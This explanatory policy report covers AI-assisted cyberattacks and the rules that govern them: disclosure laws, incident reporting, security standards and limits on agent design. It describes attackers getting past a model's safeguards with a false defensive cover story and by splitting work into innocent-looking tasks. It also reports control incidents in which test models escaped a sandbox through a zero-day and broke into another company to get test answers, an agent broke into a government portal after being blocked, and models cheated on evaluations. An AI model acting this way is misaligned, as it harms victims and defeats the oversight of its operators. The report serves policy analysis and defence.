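# Governing the use of general-purpose AI models in cyberattacks: transparency, incident reporting, security standards and limits on agent design

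## How an AI-assisted cyberattack is put together and where rules can act

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, from translating a letter to writing software, and companies can build it into many products. The most capable of these models at a given time are called frontier models. Because they read and write computer code well, they can also find flaws in code and help people exploit them. That skill is as useful to the people who defend computer systems as it is to criminals and spies. Governments have mostly relied on rules that require developers to disclose what their models can do, rules that require incident reporting, and security standards for software and the organisations that run it. Restricting how people build the AI agents that carry out attacks has been tried much less.

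A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had no time to fix.

A language model on its own only produces text. Software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. When the model's output contains a command, such as to open a web page or run a program, the harness carries it out and feeds the result back to the model to inform its next output. The model and harness together make an AI agent, which can take actions toward a goal. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reported that panellists at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October 2026 described the same division of work, with the model making the decisions and the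 surrounding software dealing with outside systems.

### The steps of an intrusion

A kill chain is the series of steps an attacker must take to prepare and carry out an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best documented case of an AI agent working through these steps. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that ran Anthropic's coding agent inside a framework the group had built.

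Human operators chose the target organisations and typed them in. The model then surveyed each target's computers and listed the services running on them. The harness ran several surveys at once and kept the findings on each victim separate.

The model supplies most of the skill in the search for a vulnerability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that large training datasets have made models particularly good at finding vulnerabilities in publicly available code, but warns that results from tests on such code do not reliably carry over to systems whose code the attacker cannot see. The harness runs the tests that show whether a suspected flaw is real. Many intrusions need no new flaw. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar gaps such as unpatched systems and default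 passwords.

The model drafts exploit code, the harness runs it and returns the outcome, and the model revises the code. In the espionage campaign, the model took one to four hours to get from the first survey to the first foothold. A human spent two to ten minutes on this stage, reading the findings and approving the attack.

That approval allowed the next step, entering the victim's system. The harness sends the exploit, while the model chooses what to send and interprets the reply. An attacker can also enter with a stolen password or trick an employee into handing one over. The attacker then doesn't need a vulnerability or an exploit, and a model may only have written the email that tricked the employee.

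The first machine an attacker reaches seldom holds what they came for, so they have to move through the network. Claude tried stolen credentials on one system after another and worked out which credentials opened which systems, while the framework kept a record of the attack across sessions. Few attackers use AI this way. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned and found that 54 had used a model to move through a network, though those 54 scored well above the average for risk. Most of the others used a model for preparation, especially writing malicious software.

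In the final stage, attackers carry out their goal, which may be copying data, locking files for ransom, or destroying systems. In an attack on one technology company, the model searched databases and sorted the stolen material by its intelligence value, and the harness combined results from many sessions. In Anthropic's example of this stage, the model works for two to six hours and the human spends five to twenty minutes, mostly approving what to take.

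Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work over the whole espionage campaign. The model also invented some findings, so the operators had to check its results. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes between assistive use, in which a human directs every step, agentic use, in which a human sets the aim and checks in, and fully autonomous use, in which no human takes part. The espionage campaign fits the agentic category.

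### One request, two purposes

A programmer at a payroll company might ask a model to "find the flaws in this code" the week before a release. A consultant hired to test the company's security might make the same request, and so might a thief who has obtained the code. All three would receive the same list of flaws. They differ in whether the owner agreed and in what they do with the list afterwards, but neither fact appears in the request.

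The same AI capabilities can help both attackers and defenders at every stage of a cyberattack, which is known as the dual-use problem. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) includes a table pairing the two sides' uses of AI agents at each stage, and concludes that the technology does not inherently favour either side. A developer therefore has to weigh hindering attackers against helping defenders when it sets its safeguards, the measures by which it blocks or detects harmful use.

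Strict safeguards on AI models can hinder defenders. After an intrusion in July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face tried to trace the attack with American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. According to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, the company switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run or alter it. Loose safeguards, however, let attackers through with a cover story. The espionage group told Claude that it worked for legitimate security firms and was running defensive tests. Its harness also split the operation into small tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own.

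Some requests are much less ambiguous than others, such as those for ransomware, which has hardly any defensive use. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic blocking work on ransomware and mass data theft outright, while sending ambiguous requests through a verification programme for defenders. But this sorting depends on what a request reveals, and a harness can hide a good deal. A request to check whether a password opens a server, for example, can look like the routine work administrators do every day.

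### Who stands along the chain

Six parties are involved between the training of a model and the damage to a victim, and each sees a different part of what happens. The entries on what developers and victims can see draw mainly on the Paris Peace Forum's white paper; the others follow from each party's position.

| Party | Part in an attack | What the party can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and usually runs it | Requests and accounts, but little of what happens to the victim; almost nothing once it has released the model's weights |
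| Access provider | Passes on use of the model, lawfully (a cloud platform) or not (a broker with fake accounts) | Its own customers |
| Harness builder | Writes the software that gives the model tools and runs the loop | Very little, if anyone can download the software |
| Attacker | Picks the target, sets the aim, approves the main steps | The whole operation |
| Software maker | Wrote the program that contains the vulnerability | The code, and the flaws that others report |
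| Victim | Runs the program and holds the data | Network traffic and activity on its own machines, but rarely whether an AI model was behind it |

Disclosure rules act on the developer. A developer that must publish what its model can do has to test the model first. The published results give software makers time to patch and governments grounds to ask for stronger safeguards. Disclosure prevents attacks only if someone acts on those results.

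Incident reporting shares information between parties after an attack. A developer that catches an attacker tells a public body, which can warn the victims and alert other developers before the same person opens an account with them. This is difficult because, as the table shows, the developer has only the attacker's requests and the victim has only evidence of the break-in, so a report from either one covers half of the event.

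Security standards act at the last stage of an attack, on the software maker and the victim. They aim to make exploits fail through fewer vulnerabilities, faster patches and better protected accounts. Standards can also require AI developers to protect their model files, which are worth stealing.

Developers apply safeguards at the point where users access their models. Verified access is an attempt to address the dual-use problem by checking the user instead of the request. Vetted users get a version of the model with fewer cyber safeguards.

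Limits on agent design would apply to whoever builds the harness. A rule might require a human to approve each move from one step to the next, or cap how many targets an agent can work on at once. Such rules are meant to make human labour a constraint again, since an attacker who has to attend to every step can attack fewer victims. They would be hard to apply to attackers who build their own frameworks, as the espionage group did, mostly from open-source tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published ten months later, reports that freely downloadable frameworks now reproduce much of that group's framework.

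*Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of AI-written disinformation that borrows the kill chain from cybersecurity, states that a defender has to interrupt only one stage of the chain. That holds for a single attempt, but less well when an attacker's agent can try another route or another victim with almost no extra effort.

### Misuse incidents and control incidents

So far the harm has started with a person who intended it. In a misuse incident, a person uses an AI model to prepare or carry out an attack. In a control incident, an AI agent takes harmful action that nobody told it to take.

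The best known control incident is the one that led Hugging Face to look for a model to help it investigate. It began while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its own models. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block high-risk cyber activity and confined the models to an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models got out through a zero-day vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. As KQED put it, they were under orders to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company. Control incidents also happen outside hacking tests. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal after it ran into blocks, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*.

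US agencies made the distinction official on 16 October 2026, in voluntary guidance on "super intelligence" (SI), the term that federal bodies now use for AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance defines an SI control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. "Uninstructed" excludes anything that the operator or an adversary directed, so an agent following commands that an attacker hid in a web page is not a control incident. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which the computer system is the target. One event can be both. The July break-in was presumably a control incident at OpenAI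 and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face.

Woodward and Rogoyski distrust the talk of models "going rogue". They say the models followed their instructions, which were to find complex paths through a computer system, and that the failure lay with the people who switched off the safeguards and did not isolate the test properly. This seems right about responsibility, and it broadly fits the official definition, since "uninstructed" refers to what the operator asked for and not to any intent in the model. They also argue that rules on the terms of a model's public release do not adequately address how organisations deploy and contain it, which is where the July failure happened.

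Reporting is difficult for different reasons after control incidents and misuse incidents. In a control incident, the developer holds the logs and is at fault, so a duty to report requires it to disclose its own failure. In a misuse incident, the attacker is an outsider who tries to stay hidden, and the developer may never learn whether the attack succeeded.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, focuses heavily on models acting without human control. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill defines "catastrophic risk" to include cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but only if they kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An espionage campaign whose operators approve each main step would seem to fall outside that definition, however much of the work the model did. The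 law's first real test came from loss-of-control incidents, and it did not cover those either. A state emergency-services official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that none of them triggered the law.

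### Three tests for a rule

The possible rules differ in how many people and organisations they must bind. A law on frontier developers applies to a handful of companies that a regulator can identify and fine. A law on harness builders would have to apply to anyone who can program, and a security standard has to cover a vast number of software makers and organisations, many of them small.

A duty to report is only as useful as what the reporting party can see, and in misuse cases that party necessarily sees only part of what happened. Some rules let it see more. For example, a developer that must verify its users learns who is making a request, where before it had only the text.

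The last test is whether attackers can avoid a rule by getting access to AI another way. The Paris Peace Forum found that brokers resell access to mainstream models through pools of fraudulent accounts. Malicious activity is also moving toward open-weight models, which attackers can run without the developer monitoring them. Attackers can also use stolen credentials. Anthropic's September report describes one who used a victim's access key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Security standards are harder to avoid this way because a patch protects against exploits for the old flaw whichever model wrote them, though attackers can still look for victims who have not installed it.

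## What is known about AI models' hacking ability and its use in real attacks

Public knowledge of AI-assisted hacking comes mostly from tests on simulated networks and from companies' accounts of attackers they have caught. The tests show what a model can do against a target that rarely has active defenses. The companies' accounts show what some attackers achieved, usually with a person directing the model and safeguards restricting it. Disclosure laws mainly add test results and reporting duties add cases, so it matters how much each kind of evidence reveals about the danger.

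### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing models' hacking skill in 2023 by questioning chatbots. It moved on to capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's newly announced Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

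Such an exercise tests one skill in isolation, but an intruder has to complete dozens of connected steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, from the first survey to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

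AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it a way in. The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the test probably overstated the models' ability. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, found that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can raise their scores above their real skill.

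Results still improved quickly. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range modelled on industrial control systems that the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview improved without a change of name, so a test result for a named model can go out of date.

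### The hardest range

AISI then spent five months building a tougher network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it.

Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and protective software on the machines. AISI planted no route through it, although its earlier ranges had deliberate weaknesses. The models had no login details and were told only to obtain the password data of the research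 section's main administrator account.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short one more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges, the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

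Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The models ran without their safeguards, so the result applies to an attacker who has bypassed those safeguards or stolen the model, not to an ordinary customer. Protective software ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms, and 15 hours would give a real security team some time to notice. A fault in the network's router also let the models reach internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, which many defences exist to prevent. AISI told Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that the models had in effect begun from "a position of assumed compromise".

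Other differences are harder to weigh. One Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. But it also had no real users making mistakes and no forgotten old systems, both of which help intruders in practice.

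AISI regards the result as a minimum that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve on. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds.

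OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own risk framework. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can, given suitable tools and access, discover unknown flaws and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the testing company Irregular, agrees that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The model scored 52 percent for evasion, against 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that score reflects skill at avoiding detection, the models have improved least at this skill, which Zero Energy barely tested.

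### Attacks that developers and security firms have caught

Anthropic discovered the Chinese espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 by monitoring its own service. The operators' cover story worked at first, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

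Anthropic's estimate that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work is based on the pace and pattern of requests, which at peak arrived several times a second, far faster than a person could type. The estimate measures how much of the work the group automated and doesn't cover how well the model did it. Claude's reported findings included credentials that didn't work and publicly available information presented as important discoveries. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted that security specialists were sceptical of the percentage. Anthropic's report includes no logs or technical traces of the attack, so outsiders cannot calculate the figure themselves.

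The newest cases come from Anthropic's September 2026 report on activity it had stopped since December 2025. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It exported whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it. Security firms have long made attackers' work harder by publishing new detections, and automated rebuilding removes much of that advantage.

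Anthropic suspects the criminals in the other main case of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. One of them broke into an online software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same operator then collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. These intrusions achieved far more than the 2025 espionage campaign, although much of the criminals' initial access came from an old problem, developers leaving passwords and keys in published apps and code.

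Anthropic does not explain how it first noticed each of these operations. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists its general sources: detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The Russian case has some outside corroboration. The group had tampered with hotel guest Wi-Fi to deliver malicious software, and Microsoft's threat researchers had described the same method in July 2026.

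OpenAI has likewise caught criminals through their accounts. It reported attempts to automate malware campaigns with its models and banned the accounts involved, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. In November 2025, Google announced that it had found malware that used AI to adapt to its surroundings during an attack. A few months earlier, security researchers had found ransomware that used an OpenAI model. In both cases, the malware itself contained evidence that AI was involved. People outside the AI companies can find such evidence only when an attacker builds a model into the attack, because code that a model helped to write may look like any other code.

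Between September 2025 and August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and helped with 337 of them, 80 of which were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. Most of the successful attacks relied on familiar weaknesses. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) reports that none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. However, AI can make familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent.

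### Tests and cases compared

The models that do best in hacking tests rarely appear in the known cases of misuse. Anthropic found criminals and spies using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Mythos and Fable models, which it attributes to the stronger models' safeguards. Limited access or undetected misuse may also explain the difference. Epoch AI, a research group, reports a broader argument that sceptics make from the lack of visible harm: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch brought no cyber catastrophe. But the absence of a catastrophe does not rule out quiet espionage or a modest rise in ordinary theft.

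The tests can also understate the danger. The espionage group broke into real organisations in September 2025, seven months before any model finished The Last Ones. This was possible because people chose the targets, approved the main steps and checked the model's claims, and because only a few of the 30 targets had to be badly defended. A test that a model must pass alone is a poor measure of how much the model adds to a competent team. A model that fails against nine networks in ten is also still useful to an attacker who can try many.

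Attackers face obstacles that testers remove. They must get past safeguards, find a way into the target and evade the defenders monitoring it. If an attack is detected, they can also lose their accounts and tools, which does not happen to a model in a simulation.

### Whether the ability is on trend

Meserole (2026) argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that AI models' hacking ability has improved steadily. Regulators could plan for steady improvement more easily than for sudden jumps. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and presented the argument to a US House subcommittee in June 2026.

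Meserole argues that AI models' hacking ability should not have surprised anyone, citing a forecast and a series of discoveries. In early 2025 researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent within roughly a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80 percent, and Anthropic reported 93 percent for Mythos. An AI agent found a flaw in a widely used database program in 2024. In spring 2025 a Berkeley team used models then available to find 15 zero-days, and that summer Google announced about 20 found by its own agent. Meserole still treats the danger as serious, noting that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used AI agents throughout their attacks.

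AISI's measurements fit this less well. AISI assigns each of its short hacking tasks the time a human expert would need, then estimates the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off. Its test set had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so AISI could no longer properly measure the length of task they could complete.

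Both accounts may be right, but about different skills. Results from METR, a research non-profit that tracks software engineering in general, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or four months with Mythos Preview included, which is close to a steady trend. SWE-bench Verified also measures software engineering rather than intrusion. The counts of zero-days come from different teams looking at different programs, so they are weak evidence of a smooth curve. Hacking skill could well have risen faster than software skill in general.

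Regulators may not be able to predict when a model will gain a particular ability, even from a smooth trend. AISI had its own trend data when it designed Zero Energy, yet expected it to last much longer than it did. Disclosure rules that rely on developers to forecast when models will gain such abilities face the same difficulty.

### The gap in evidence about misuse

In its July 2026 white paper, the Paris Peace Forum argues that the most consequential gap for governance is the lack of evidence about actual misuse, and that the debate over capability distracts from it. Developers and governments have developed methods for testing models before release, but nobody has built a comparable system for recording what attackers do with them afterwards. The Forum assumes that attackers use AI and wants to know how much it adds to what they could already do, and what harm results.

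There is no agreed standard for marking a cyber incident as AI-related. Victims can rarely tell whether an attacker used a model, and they have little reason to find out, because during an intrusion they need to stop the malicious program regardless of who or what wrote it. The Forum concedes that even pooling everyone's records may not reveal whether AI made a phishing email more convincing or an exploit quicker to write. It expects such records to be more useful for tracking how the threat changes over time than for settling individual cases.

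The Forum's white paper cites industry data showing that AI-enabled operations by attackers rose by about 89 percent in 2025. It also explains that security firms usually cannot tell from their own observations whether an attacker used AI. Some of the increase may therefore reflect investigators looking harder for AI use, or attributing more activity to it, rather than a real rise.

The Forum plans to publish an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index, starting in November 2026, that combines what AI companies, security firms and public agencies know. Partners would contribute what they already publish or choose to share. That makes it easier for companies to join, but the index would lack whatever they leave out.

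AI companies' threat reports are incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude, so it cannot follow an attacker who switches to another company's model or an open-weight one. It also catches conspicuous or careless attackers more easily. The espionage group was detected because its activity was so persistent, and one of the ShinyHunters suspects exposed his server address and several credentials. An attacker who worked slowly and spread requests over many accounts would be much less likely to appear in a threat report.

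Companies then report only some of the misuse they see. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) points out that the study of 832 banned accounts included only those on which Anthropic had enough detail for a thorough assessment. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 percent of the 832 had used AI to make tools for attacks. That share cannot be taken as the rate among attackers in general, or even among all the accounts Anthropic banned.

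AI companies have commercial reasons both to publicise their models' dangers and to keep quiet about them. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some announcements about dangerous models are meant to impress investors, at a time when AI companies need enormous amounts of capital. Anthropic also argues, in its report on the espionage campaign, that the abilities the attackers used make Claude crucial for defence. But publishing detailed cases invites blame and can make a company look worse than those that publish nothing. Claude appears in most of the detailed public cases, which may reflect Anthropic's willingness to publish more than attackers' choice of model.

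## What developers must disclose about cyber capabilities

Companies that publish their own test results and threat reports choose what to leave out. California, New York and the European Union require some disclosure, while the US federal government asks developers for early access to their models.

| Rule | Who must comply | Who gets the information | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
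| California's SB 53 | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The public; a state emergency office for risks from internal use | At or before release; internal-use summaries every three months by default | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers above the same computing threshold whose models have a link to New York | The public and a state regulator | At or before release | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
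| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | By the time the model goes on the EU market, with a short grace period | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; developers volunteer | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | None |

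### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company sets the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous, what it does once a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model files. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The bill sets no thresholds of its own. A company complies by describing its approach and following it, which is easier if the description is vague.

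The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the document in which AI companies already describe a new model's abilities and safety tests, can serve as the report. Companies may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

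The assessments required by law have to cover only catastrophic risk, which excludes cyberattacks carried out under meaningful human oversight. A company could therefore find that its model makes human hackers far more effective and legally omit this from its report, though OpenAI publishes such findings voluntarily. The definition of catastrophic risk is broader for biological and other mass-casualty weapons, where "expert-level assistance" to a person is enough if it could contribute to large-scale harm.

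Some of the most capable models have not been released outside the companies that built them, so California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. As an example of the danger, Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* describes an experimental version of Astra that gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, without staff noticing immediately. The summaries are confidential, and the Office must limit them to staff who need to see them. The law lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government and other agencies but contains no such provision for these summaries, so a warning in one might never reach the people defending the systems at risk.

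Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that qualifies as large. The same penalty applies to materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely copies the California law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The framework requirements and the definition of catastrophic risk come directly from the California law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California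 Makeover* (2026). New York's law therefore has the same gap on models that assist human hackers.

The amended act will apply from 1 January 2027 to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is more than repeat offenders risk in California. New York's main addition is to give broad rule-writing power to the Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers. The department may be able to ask for more detail about cyber tests than California's law requires.

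### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to more models than the American rules because its computing threshold is a tenth of the American one. A provider whose model crosses the EU threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and keep documentation that the Commission's AI Office can demand.

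The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance in another way.

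Signatories must assess four specified risks, including cyber offence. The Code defines this as enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, and the definition covers making it much easier for people to become attackers. European regulators can therefore ask about the kind of help to human hackers that the California definition leaves out.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. It describes the model, the tests, their results and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 extra working days to deliver it. The Office's copy can be redacted only where national security law requires it. The company has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so in Europe the public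 may see much less than the Office does.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to the legal news site Mondaq. One set asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies and asked about copyright and training data.

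A company with €10 billion in turnover can be fined up to €300 million for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can test the model itself, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. SB 53 gives California's officials none of these powers. The Office can also learn about a model from businesses that build products on it, which can complain about its provider.

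### Early access for the US government

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, decides which models score high enough to be a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can voluntarily give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose those partners.

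President Trump's order expressly rules out using the voluntary review scheme to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, so officials cannot hold a model back under it, and a company that declines to take part faces no penalty. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that GPT-6 Astra had gone through the review and that officials had not asked for changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers were satisfied or asked for nothing because they could not require changes.

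The scheme's value depends on what defenders do with the extra weeks. The order also creates a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find vulnerabilities, check them and coordinate patches. Defenders who use a strong model before criminals can may be able to fix some of the flaws it would expose. But 30 days is a short time for a hospital or a water company to install a patch, even after the software maker has written one.

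### How companies set cyber thresholds

The American laws leave each company to decide when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. A model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can attack many well-protected systems without human direction. The framework requires strong safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model, and also during development and internal use if the model is Critical.

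In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, because of recent internal tests, it could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical capability. This is a cautious way to apply a threshold, because the company must show that a model is below it. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI then made the model's files harder to steal, monitored all internal use of the model with tools and paused work that did not meet the new requirements. Before the release on 3 September, OpenAI also said it would at first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.

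The classification still involves judgement. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reported that, in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that could run code outside the browser's sandbox, the sealed compartment meant to contain malicious web pages. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These findings may be consistent, because there is no agreed measure of how secure a target must be to count as "well-protected" or "fully hardened".

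Other companies use different criteria. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework based its threshold on whether a model would help attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold for them. A model's rating under one company's policy is therefore of little use for comparing it with a competitor's model.

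A threshold also reveals less once models have passed it. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical, as GPT-6 Astra was, and OpenAI has no higher level of cyber risk to test for, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in the newsletter thezvi. Readers have to look at the test results to see whether the danger has grown.

### One system card and its readers

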